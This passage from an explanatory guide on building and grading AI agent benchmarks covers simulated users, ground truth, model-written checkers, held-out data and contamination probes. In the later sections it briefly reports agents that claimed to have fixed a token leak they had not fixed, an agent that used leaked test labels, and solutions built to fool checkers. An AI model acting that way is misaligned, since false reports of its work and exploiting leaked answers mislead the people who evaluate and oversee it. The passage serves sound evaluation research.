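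*ToolTurns* (2026) applies a similar design to 2,620 requests that leave out something the agent needs. The simulated user supplies the missing context if the agent asks, then makes two follow-up requests. The best success rate was 69.6% for individual requests but 39.8% for whole dialogues.

For the manager's session, the evaluator would give the simulator three facts: the quarters to compare, the closure of Leeds and the one-page limit. The evaluator would also have to decide when the simulator should reveal them. In the original session, she mentioned Leeds after a report that blamed it, but nobody knows whether she would have done so after a better one.

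### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

Simulated users were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the user, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15.3% of messages from people. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong, and they tended to volunteer complete details early, while a person might begin with little more than a first name and the word "return". In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt that used these findings to ask for more lifelike behaviour made some habits more human, but the simulator's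 overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index.

Success rates also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who use a simulator should report which one, just as they report the harness.

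The same study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never passed with a simulated user to those it always passed, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants, it was 45.2%. This gap is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated user. The second difference may be partly due to chance, because the researchers had classified each task from only five runs.

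The simulator also represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Developers who study only failures with simulated users may also fix the wrong things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated-user failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the real-user failures. Real users more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. Some of these user errors may come from role-playing. Participants in both studies were following a script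 about somebody else's order, and a manager asking about her own shops is less likely to forget what she wanted.

Both studies cover customer service, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for office work. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks from every domain to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

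Merged instructions are a sensible default for the invented suite because they give every agent the same information. The evaluator could also run some tasks with a simulated user and report those results separately. If the assistant passed 30 of 40 tasks with merged instructions and 22 of the same 40 with a simulated user, the 20-percentage-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much merging raises the pass rate above what it would be with real users. It would probably be an underestimate if the simulator were as cooperative as those in the τ-bench studies.

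### Testing the finished task

A rebuilt task can be a poor test even if it matches its session perfectly. Anthropic's criterion that two experts should independently reach the same verdict is easiest to apply to finished work. The evaluator can give two analysts the merged instruction and several completed reports, and ask each analyst to pass or fail every report without conferring. In the manager's case, the analysts would probably agree about the period and the page limit. If they disagreed about whether an explanation went deep enough, the evaluator would need to tighten the instruction or the standard for passing.

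The task should also state everything the grader checks, unless a competent person could reasonably infer it. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests looked in one particular place. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, that asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it, so agents that stopped at that score, as instructed, failed.

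In the sales task, the instruction has to state that the manager wants Leeds left out. A closed shop reduces sales, so a good analyst might otherwise put it at the top of the list. The agent doesn't need to be told that its figures must match the workbook. The instruction should also name an output folder so that the grader can find the page. The manager never specified one, but adding it does less harm than failing good work because the grader couldn't find it.

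The last test is a *reference solution*, a known working result that passes every grader. It proves that the task can be solved and that the graders accept at least one good answer. The one-page summary that the manager accepted is a natural candidate, but an analyst should check it first because the manager may have missed a mistake.

A reference solution can't show whether the graders reject bad work, so the evaluator can also grade the first report from the same session, which compared the wrong months. If that report passes, the graders are too lenient. A second correct report, written by someone who hasn't seen the reference solution, would help show whether the graders are too strict.

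When a task includes a simulated user, a single finished file is less useful as a reference because the solution includes a conversation that changes from trial to trial. Shi and colleagues instead used customer-service agents written by experts as the reference. These agents passed 82.2% of the simulated conversations, while the best agent built by an AI system passed 23.9%. The expert result is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

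Lv and colleagues also ran agents on their draft tasks to look for faults such as missing context, vague wording and shortcuts that bypassed the files. They repaired a task only if the original session supported the change. Without this rule, repeated fixes could have turned a real request into one that was just easy to grade.

### Adding faults and clutter on purpose

Some evaluators deliberately make the restored environment worse, because real computers lack programs, lose their connections and fill up with old files. *DuMateBench* reproduces all three problems. Its agents start with only general-purpose software and have 30 minutes, two processors and 8 GB of memory. The network fails briefly at the start, and every 45 seconds after that the test system may block addresses, slow the connection or prevent the agent from finding websites. These faults don't affect the agent's connection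 to its own model.

The researchers measured the effect of clutter separately. They kept the old and irrelevant files already in each workspace and added backups, duplicates, outdated versions, and files with conflicting or corrupted contents. At the highest level, the additions were based on every file in the workspace, up to ten per task. Five harnesses, all running Claude Opus 4.8, received these scores out of 1, which combine fixed checks with a model judge's grading.

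| Harness | Original clutter | Highest clutter | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.855 | 0.838 | 1.7 |
| Hermes | 0.818 | 0.617 | 20.1 |
| Claude Code | 0.814 | 0.629 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 0.798 | 0.694 | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 0.582 | 0.487 | 9.5 |

All the harnesses ran the same model, so the differences in loss must come largely from the harnesses. The extra files also changed the ranking, moving OpenCode from fourth place to second. DuMate lost very little, but it may suit these workspaces unusually well because it is the researchers' own product and the tasks come from its users' sessions. Another limitation is that the experiment used only one model.

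The researchers didn't vary the missing software or network faults in the same way, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much these problems hurt each agent's performance. Slower agents were also exposed to more possible network faults. DuMate with Opus 4.8 took about 17 minutes per task, long enough for about 23 rounds of possible faults, while the fastest combination finished in under five minutes and faced about six. This is realistic, since a connection has more time to fail during slower work, but it means the results mix an agent's speed with its ability to recover from faults.

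Adding clutter can also make a task unfair. If the evaluator put a second workbook with different September figures beside the manager's, and the instruction didn't name the right one, two analysts could reasonably give different answers. The merged instruction does name the right workbook. Still, the clutter the manager had in her folder is better evidence of what the assistant will face than anything the evaluator invents. If the evaluator adds more, they should also run the same tasks without it, so that readers can see how much the additions lower the score.

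### Consent and private files

Replaying a session means copying someone's files and giving them to other agents, often run by other companies. A manager, for example, may have agreed to let her software supplier use her data to improve its product without expecting her order book to go to several of the supplier's competitors. Publishing the task would make the order book available to everyone.

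Brueckner and colleagues sent *K-Bench* users' files to outside companies, choosing services configured not to retain the files or train on them. This limits what happens to the files afterwards, but the users had no chance to refuse. The invented evaluator recruited the testers, so it can ask each of them, before recording starts, for separate permission to replay their files internally, send them to outside companies, and publish them.

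The manager can't give permission on behalf of the customers named in her workbook. The evaluator could delete their names, but if sales fell because one large customer stopped ordering, the workbook would no longer show that. Replacing each customer's name with a different invented name, used consistently, preserves the pattern. A local reader might still identify the business from the closure of one Leeds shop in August, so the evaluator may also have to change the city and month in both the workbook and the instruction.

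*DuMateBench* removes personal details, passwords and private addresses, excludes sessions that can't be safely anonymised, and publishes the rest. Lv and colleagues replace private online services with simulated ones where possible and withhold the raw logs. Zhong and colleagues released none of their tasks because the sessions contained internal company material. They advise anyone who repeats their method to obtain authorisation, restrict access and record what they redact or restore.

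Another option is to write tasks without copying any individual request. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* matches the distribution of real requests but builds its tasks from public software records and written business scenarios. For the invented suite, the evaluator could write a new sales question about a fictional chain of shops, with a workbook to match. The task would contain no one's confidential information, but it would also lack oddities that people don't think to invent, such as a shop that closed mid-quarter and whose manager forgot to mention it.

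## Choosing ground truth for each domain

A restored task still needs ground truth, and any standard the evaluator chooses will reject some correct work and accept some wrong work. Grading ranges from checking for a required calendar entry, which takes almost no judgment, to choosing between two cover letters, which is almost entirely a matter of judgment.

### Final states, exact answers and software tests

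A *required final state* needs the least judgement. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, checks the company's records after the agent has talked to a simulated customer. Someone has to build the database, write the company's policy and work out how the records should look after each request. The agent may take any route to that state. The check wrongly fails an agent that reaches a different but equally good end state that nobody thought of.

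Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in this way when it used a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic, which made the model, considers the model's solution better for the user than the expected one. The airline might disagree, and the expected end state doesn't establish whose interests should come first. An evaluator who finds such a case can accept the new end state or close the loophole in the policy. Either choice is defensible, but both change the task, so the evaluator then has to rerun or regrade the agents tested earlier.

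A final-state check can miss errors if it covers only what should have changed. For example, the hypothetical office assistant could move a meeting to three o'clock as requested but delete another one to make room. The evaluator therefore also has to check that the rest of the calendar is still there.

Lv and colleagues apply the same idea to files. After each trial in *RealClawBench*, a program written for that task inspects the workspace and anything the agent printed. It may check that a file exists, has a valid structure and meets the content requirements. For a task to make an educational animation, the program checks that the script is in the right place, is valid code and contains the required scenes, but it doesn't check whether the animation looks good.

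The researchers acknowledge that these checks can miss maintainability, design quality, security, and partial but useful progress. In one task, agents had to stop an error message from leaking access tokens. Some made a mostly correct repair but left out a required confirmation line. Others lost essential login functions and then reported that they had fixed the leak. Both kinds of attempt failed, although most users would much prefer the first.

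An *exact answer* suits questions with one short, stable result. BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to verify. Its question writers must ensure that no other answer fits and that the answer won't soon change. (The answer can also be a measurement that the evaluator has withheld, which the next section covers.) With exact-answer grading, correct work is marked wrong when the key is wrong or too narrow. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs AI benchmarks, had to correct errors and ambiguities in the answer keys for AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long documents. Lucky guesses are also marked correct under exact-answer grading. If the manager's shops were in four regions, an agent guessing at random would have a one in four chance of naming the region with the largest fall.

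For code, the evaluator can use *hidden software tests*. SWE-bench Verified runs a project's own test suite on an agent's repair, which passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Such tests take a lot of work to create unless programmers have already written them. They can reject good code for irrelevant reasons. Artificial Analysis had to change its setup for SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures. Tests also let some wrong repairs pass, as those in SWE-bench Verified do. Even a repair that works may be code nobody wants to maintain, so FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark of 132 coding tasks, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them.

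### Expert work and written criteria

None of these methods can grade an explanation of why sales fell. The evaluator could instead ask an expert to do the task and use the *expert's finished work* as the standard. BLADE, a data-analysis benchmark that Brueckner and colleagues describe, uses analyses collected from independent experts to grade an agent's decisions, such as which variables and statistical models to use. This is expensive because several people have to do every task in full. The method can also reject a sound choice that none of the experts made, and if they all made the same mistake, an agent that repeats it will pass.

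A *rubric written for the task* lists what a good result should contain without requiring it to resemble anyone's finished work. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation. The benchmark has seven themes and five axes of evaluation (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey). A reply's score is the number of points it earns divided by the maximum available (*TheraAgent*, 2026).

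Suppose the criteria for a conversation about chest pain are worth 20 points, eight of them for telling the user to call an ambulance. A reply that omits this advice but meets every other criterion scores 60%, even though the omission could be fatal. Average scores can hide such failures. According to the 2025 survey, models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than their average, and emergencies were among their weak points.

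Rubrics also deny points to good answers. On HealthBench Professional, a harder version based on clinicians' work, physicians' own answers scored only 43.7 out of 100, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a collection of published results. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, ChatGPT for Clinicians 59.0, and the highest-scoring system listed in May 2026, MDIA v1.0.53, 62.7. The physicians worked in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. Some of their lost points may reflect real mistakes, but a competent doctor can also leave out things that another doctor included in the rubric. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and may have favoured its own. The scores are also a poor guide to performance on everyday medical questions. According to the benchmark's summary on Wizwand, OpenAI deliberately included more examples that its recent models found difficult,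 and in about a third of the examples physicians were trying to make a model fail.

A result can satisfy every criterion in a rubric and still contain an invented fact that the rubric doesn't cover. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, therefore checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to work with a serious fabrication, however many criteria it meets.

Writing ten criteria for each of 200 tasks would take the hypothetical evaluator a long time. A *general rubric* avoids this by applying the same criteria to every task. *K-Bench* grades all its scientific requests on the same eight dimensions, including accuracy and communication, and defines 8 out of 10 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. A criterion such as "scientific accuracy" gives the grader no facts to check against, so a convincing mistake can easily pass. In *K-Bench*, accuracy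 averaged 6.22 and communication 7.33, so averaging the dimensions would let clear writing offset weak science.

What counts as "acceptable" under a general rubric also depends heavily on the judge. The three model judges in *K-Bench* ranked the nine models similarly, but depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8. Such a rubric can help compare agents, but it's weak evidence that any of them is good enough to use.

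### Expert preference between two results

Experts who struggle to score a report may find it easier to choose the better of two. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this *expert preference* as its main grading method for professional work. Recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied the assignments and finished work from their own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Each task received about five human reviews before use.

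For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model could require about 2,000 hours of expert time.

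Grading by preference can fail correct work, because a usable budget loses if the expert's is slightly better. It can also pass wrong work when both results share an error or when good formatting distracts the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study and did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. Removing the labels didn't fully hide which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself.

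Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons in 2025. By December of that year, OpenAI reported about 70.9% for GPT-5.2, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). In GDPval-AA, a later version, a model compares the work. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. By the usual Elo formula, a model with a ten-point lead would win about 51% of the time, and each of these ratings has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale is anchored to another model rather than to a human expert, so the ratings don't measure whether any of these models does better work than a professional, which was the purpose of the original GDPval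 score.

A model judge can also compare an agent's work directly with the expert's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did this to estimate the economic value of AI work. When its three candidate judges were checked for consistency, each pair gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. That is slightly above the 71% agreement among GDPval's human experts, but models may agree because they share preferences.

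### When a model writes the checking program

An evaluator with 200 tasks might have a model write the checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They gave an agent a task's instruction and environment, and asked it to write a program that would accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. Then they ran the program on solutions the agent hadn't seen. The 222 tasks came from six existing benchmarks and had 4,993 test solutions. Of these, 1,566 were valid, including many that differed from the reference solution in wording or method. The other 3,427 were invalid, including 798 deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

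Across 19 models in the same harness, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. On average, the programs accepted 27.7% of valid solutions when they had to check a final state, compared with 40.2% for code and 79.2% for tool calls. Checking a final state requires little judgment, but the checks that models write often reject legitimate ways of reaching it.

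Most of the wrong rejections (87.9% to 96.0% in records from nine of the models) came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools but omitted a harmless lookup that the rules allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. In a retail task, a list of office items left out headphones, with the same result. The agents missed such faults in their own tests, either because they tried only solutions that fit the mistaken assumption or because they never got a correct solution to pass.

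Running the reference solution would catch the programs that reject everything. Existing checks need testing too. Before their experiment, Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of 267 tasks because the original benchmarks had faulty graders or answer keys. In 35 of those tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) compared checking programs with a model judge that examined the evidence afresh each time. Its 97 tasks use copies of web services for project management, messaging, file storage and calendars. One comparison used 99 failed results and 36 correct ones from tasks involving collections of items, and DeepSeek Flash both wrote the programs and acted as the judge. The programs accepted fewer of the failed results than the judge did (3.5% compared with 31.7%), but also fewer of the correct ones (77.8% compared with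 98.6%).

Those differences could change a benchmark score considerably. Suppose the invented assistant gets 30 of its 50 file and calendar tasks right, a true success rate of 60%, and the same error rates apply. The programs would pass about 24 results (30 × 0.778 + 20 × 0.035), for a score of 48%, while the judge would pass about 36 (30 × 0.986 + 20 × 0.317), for a score of 72%.

The judge did better than the programs on results that agents had produced in the ordinary way. Its *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected) was 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs. But a typical check by the judge took 20.69 seconds, while running a finished program took 0.58 seconds.

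Programs can also store an answer that they should look up each time. One task asked the agent to reassign a garden plot and keep its initial status. DeepSeek Pro wrote one of the programs when that status was "Active", and the program stored the word. After Ning and colleagues changed the starting status to "Dormant", the program rejected a correct result that kept "Dormant" and accepted a wrong one that changed it to "Active". When the researchers changed a requirement in this way across 48 groups of tasks, the number of Flash's 96 programs that judged every main test case correctly fell from 89 to 83, and the number for Pro fell from 83 to 81. The invented evaluator may change names and dates to protect the testers' privacy, so it would be safer to make those changes before a model writes the checks.

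### When experts disagree

Experts who grade in place of a program may not agree on a single right answer. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on how a physician responded to it. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between.

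Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree (odds ratio 2.55), while real medical uncertainty made no difference (1.01). Perhaps doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. An evaluator should therefore look for missing information before concluding that a question has no agreed answer. But this won't resolve most disagreements, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

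Suppose one analyst blames the manager's fall in sales on the July price rise, another blames a lost customer, and the workbook supports both. If the evaluator accepts only one cause, good reports will fail. A better rubric would accept either, provided that the report gives the correct figures and doesn't claim that the data rule out the other. It would also accept some reports that emphasise the less important cause, but that seems reasonable when the analysts can't agree which one it is.

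Disagreement about a finished report needs to be handled differently. If three of five analysts pass the report and two fail it, a majority vote records only a pass. A score of 0.6 preserves the split but is harder to combine with results from pass-or-fail tasks. The evaluator could drop every task that divides the analysts, but the benchmark would then no longer test much of the judgement that people want from an office assistant.

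### Ground truth for the invented suite

The evaluator can use more than one kind of ground truth in a domain. For research tasks, Anthropic suggests checking that sources support the claims, that the answer covers the key facts and that the sources are reliable. Expert preference is worth its cost mainly for drafting, where quality matters even after a document meets all its requirements. These are the choices for the four invented domains:

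| Domain | Ground truth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files and calendars | Required final state, including everything that should stay the same | A program can inspect the disk and calendar, whatever route the agent took |
| Spreadsheet analysis | Exact answers for figures; a task rubric based on two analysts' separate work for explanations | The figures have one correct value, but several explanations may be reasonable |
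| Web research | Exact answers, with a date, for single facts; a task rubric of key facts and acceptable sources for longer reports | Facts change, and a report can be accurate but leave out something essential |
| Document drafting | A task rubric for required content; expert preference on a sample for quality | Good documents can differ completely in wording, and comparing all of them would take too much expert time |

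## Using held-out data as an answer key and as a test of the suite

Evaluators use the term "held-out data" for two things. They can hide part of a dataset from an agent, ask the agent to predict it, and grade the prediction against the hidden part. They can also hide whole tasks from agents and their developers to test whether a good score on the published tasks carries over to tasks nobody could prepare for.

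### Hidden data as the answer key

In the invented example, the manager's workbook ends in September. Once she has her October figures, the evaluator could give agents the old workbook, ask them to forecast each shop's October sales, and compare the forecasts with the actual sales. The actual sales serve as the answer key, so nobody has to write one and analysts have no answer to disagree about. But few of the 200 tasks ask for anything that later data could confirm. For example, no later data would show which of two cover letters is better.

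The method suits machine-learning work much better. In *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), agents attempt 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Kaggle doesn't release its hidden test data, so the benchmark's makers split each contest's public training data into a new training set and a new test set. The agent trains a model, normally within 24 hours, and submits predictions for the test set. A program scores the predictions against the withheld labels and checks whether the score would have won a medal on the contest's original leaderboard. The medals allow only a rough comparison between agents and people, because the human entrants predicted different test data.

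In October 2024 the best agent won medals in about 17% of the contests. By November 2026, *Pro^2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% within 24 hours, which equalled the best earlier result in its comparison, and 76.0% within 48 hours. These last two figures each come from a single run, and they differ by four medals. The benchmark's instructions recommend at least three runs, so it isn't clear how much the extra day helped.

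The comparison leaves out agents that used feedback from the test set. Another agent, Disarray, had already scored 77.8% in February 2026, but the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard marks it as having used leaked test labels.

### Leaks between the visible and hidden parts

In one of the 75 contests, agents predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed. A field in the data gives the username of the person who bought the pizza, if known, so an agent can predict the outcome perfectly without learning anything about requests. Files in three other contests reveal the test labels or make a near-perfect score trivial. Together, the four contests could raise an agent's medal rate by up to 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers have postponed the repairs until a second version to avoid invalidating the scores already on the leaderboard.

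Leaks can also come from how the evaluator splits the data. In a speech-recognition contest, some speakers appear in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well partly because it has learned their voices, so its score may overstate how well it would understand new speakers. Putting all of a speaker's recordings in the same set fixes this. Likewise, if the evaluator in the invented example wanted to know how well an agent predicts new customers' orders, they would have to hide all the orders from some customers rather than a random selection of orders.

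Forecasting tasks need training and test data split by time. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents years of data on futures contracts and asked them to build models that rank the contracts by their returns over the next 20 trading days. They removed the names and dates so that a language model couldn't rely on memorized market history. They also left out the 41 trading days between the training data and the first test period. Without this gap, often called an embargo, the last training returns would overlap with the first test returns.

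Many agents overestimated their models' scores because they checked them on randomly chosen days. In 26 of the 28 runs that did this, the agent reported a score more than 0.2 higher than it later achieved on hidden data. The score was a rank correlation, and typical real scores were only around 0.1, so this error was huge. Neighbouring days have nearly identical features and overlapping returns, so the models had in effect already seen most of the answers. In the 115 runs that set aside a block of later days instead, the typical error was close to zero. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own estimates would have rewarded the runs with the worst checks.

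Even a properly separated period can be unusual. The agents could practise on about a year of data from before the four years used for scoring, and the markets behaved differently in that year. When agents only had to make predictions, 96% of valid runs scored below zero on the practice year, but 98% scored above zero in all four scoring years. In a separate experiment, agents staked virtual money on their models. Eight agents reversed their predictions to suit the practice year, and they lost 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions. Several test periods are therefore much safer than one, though all of these come from a single market history.

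*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent can infer a hidden property without reading a hidden file. Some tasks reveal the property through a predictable order or a repeated template, and others through the evaluator's responses.

### What a simple baseline adds

An evaluator can learn little from a prediction score without knowing what score an agent could get with almost no work. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) calculates a "do-nothing" score for each Kaggle contest it uses. Depending on the contest, this is the score for ranking cases at random, returning each tweet unchanged, or predicting the same average value for every pixel.

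A competent conventional model is a harder baseline. In the staking experiments, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 increased their virtual balance by 20.2% on average, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The platform's own model would have returned 28.2%, and no agent beat it. Bencsik and colleagues built both the platform and that model, and the scoring rewards predictions that differ from the model's, so the margin might be smaller under another scoring rule.

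Running a task without its data is also a useful check. *DSGym* (2026) did this with three data analysis benchmarks. Without the files, agents' performance fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. On the latter two, agents could earn much of their score without analyzing the data. They may have remembered the datasets or guessed well from general knowledge.

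The evaluator could compare the sales forecast with a baseline that repeats last October's sales. If the agent's average error were 8% and the baseline's 9%, the forecast would be accurate mainly because the shops' sales barely change from year to year.

### A good forecast with a bad explanation

Suppose one agent attributes the fall in the manager's sales to the July price rise, and another attributes it to the loss of a large customer. If both forecast weak October sales and the held-out figures confirm this, the figures can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

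To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs a case where they predict different results. Both would predict steady sales at a shop that kept its old prices and never served the lost customer. A shop that kept its old prices but did serve the customer would be more useful, because only the second explanation predicts a fall there. Even then, something else could have affected its sales.

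The same limit applies to the financial models. Some of them predicted returns in four separate years, but Bencsik and colleagues did not study the economic mechanisms behind the signals. A task that calls for an explanation therefore still needs a rubric for it, however well the agent forecasts.

### Hidden tasks as a test of the public score

Once an evaluator publishes tasks, scores on them can rise for reasons unrelated to ability. One is *contamination*, a model's earlier exposure to the tasks or their solutions, usually in its training data. Another is tuning, since developers can fit an agent's prompts, harness or retry rules to the public tasks even if the model has never seen them (Xiao, 2026, *ClawProBench*).

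A set of similar but unpublished tasks can reveal both. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, several families of models scored up to 13% lower on GSM1k, a private counterpart to a well-known arithmetic benchmark, than on the original.

Suppose the invented evaluator publishes 120 of the 200 tasks, keeps 60 private and puts the last 20 in reserve. The assistant passes 72% of the public tasks and 60% of the private ones. The gap is 12 percentage points, and its standard error is

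√(0.72 × 0.28 / 120 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60) ≈ 0.075, or about 7.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 27 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same pass rates, the evaluator would need about 123 tasks in each set for the gap to be twice its standard error.

The private tasks might also be harder. If the evaluator assigned tasks to the two sets at random, any difference in difficulty would be due to chance, and the standard error already allows for that. But an evaluator might keep the confidential tasks private, and those could well involve messier files and more complicated work. The evaluator can check for this by running an older agent, with a model that finished training before the tasks were published and a harness that nobody tuned to them. If it scored 55% on the public tasks and 45% on the private ones, difficulty would probably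 account for most of the assistant's gap.

Tasks from the same tester should go in the same split, for the same reason that recordings of the same speaker should. If a manager's question about sales were public and her question about supplier costs were private, a developer who had tuned an agent to the first would have an advantage on the second, because both use her workbook.

*NitiBench+* has 498 public questions, drawn by the same method as its private ones and with no overlap between the two sets. Thirteen models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The benchmark's makers conclude that any new model that scores much higher on the public set than on the private one "has seen the validation split". That goes a little too far, since tuning could have the same effect, but a difference in difficulty between the sets would be unlikely to explain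 such a gap.

The main set in *ClawProBench* includes tasks that require features specific to OpenClaw, such as its memory and scheduled jobs, while the 68 "holdout" tasks contain only office-style work on files. Xiao chose holdout tasks partly because models disagreed on them. Across 29 models, the rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.54. The holdout is useful for repeated tests of reliability, but a lower score on it than on the main set would be almost no evidence of contamination.

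### Tasks from a later period

An evaluator can keep making new tasks instead of keeping existing ones secret. Lv and colleagues did this by drawing 34 more tasks from later OpenClaw sessions, using the same rules for filtering, rewriting and scoring. Cleaning left 3,505 sessions, the quality filter left 606, and 512 of those had results that a program could score. Each release has its own version number and never changes, so scores on the earlier tasks remain comparable.

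The later tasks can't have been in the training data of a model released before them, but there are only 34 of them. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the original 281 tasks. If it did equally well on the new ones, the standard error there would be about 8 points, and its score would have to fall by roughly 17 points before the drop was clearly more than chance. Lv and colleagues could collect more sessions, but that would take longer and give the mix of requests more time to change.

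Another approach is to test only models whose training data ends before a contest began, as *TML-Bench* (2026) does with Kaggle-style contests. This is sound, but it rules out the newest models, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

### Marker strings and OpenAI's contamination probe

Benchmark makers often put a *canary string*, a long, unique sequence of characters, in every file they publish. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it before they train a model. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on the files. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the tasks, because someone may have copied them to another website without the string.

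An evaluator can also try to extract the solutions from the model directly, as OpenAI did in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The benchmark's 500 problems come from public software projects, whose human-written fixes are also public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task never mentioned. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software.

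For each problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's number, its description, the human fix and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could vary its instructions and questions and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a model judge labelled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

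| Model | What the published prompt gave it | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task number and part of the problem's title | The file, the function and the exact condition that the fix added |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task number and the subject of the problem | The file, the function, the four changed lines and the comment above them, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task number | Details of the description, the corrected code and its line numbers |

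These replies are very hard to explain without exposure during training. But the published results don't include the share of the 500 tasks that each model could reproduce, so they can't be used to correct a score or to rank the three models by contamination. The replies also came from persistent questioning by a model that knew the answers. An agent working on the same bug may never recall the fix, or may solve the problem without it. And because the fixes are in public software, a model could have learned them there without its developer training on the benchmark.

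OpenAI argues that exposure helped models pass by giving them details that the tests required but the tasks left out. The "edit_only" case supports this for one task, but the probe doesn't measure how many points exposure added overall. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because many of its tests were faulty. That seems reasonable, because nobody could tell how much of a small improvement came from memory. It switched to SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probe found rarer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

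### Answers on the web

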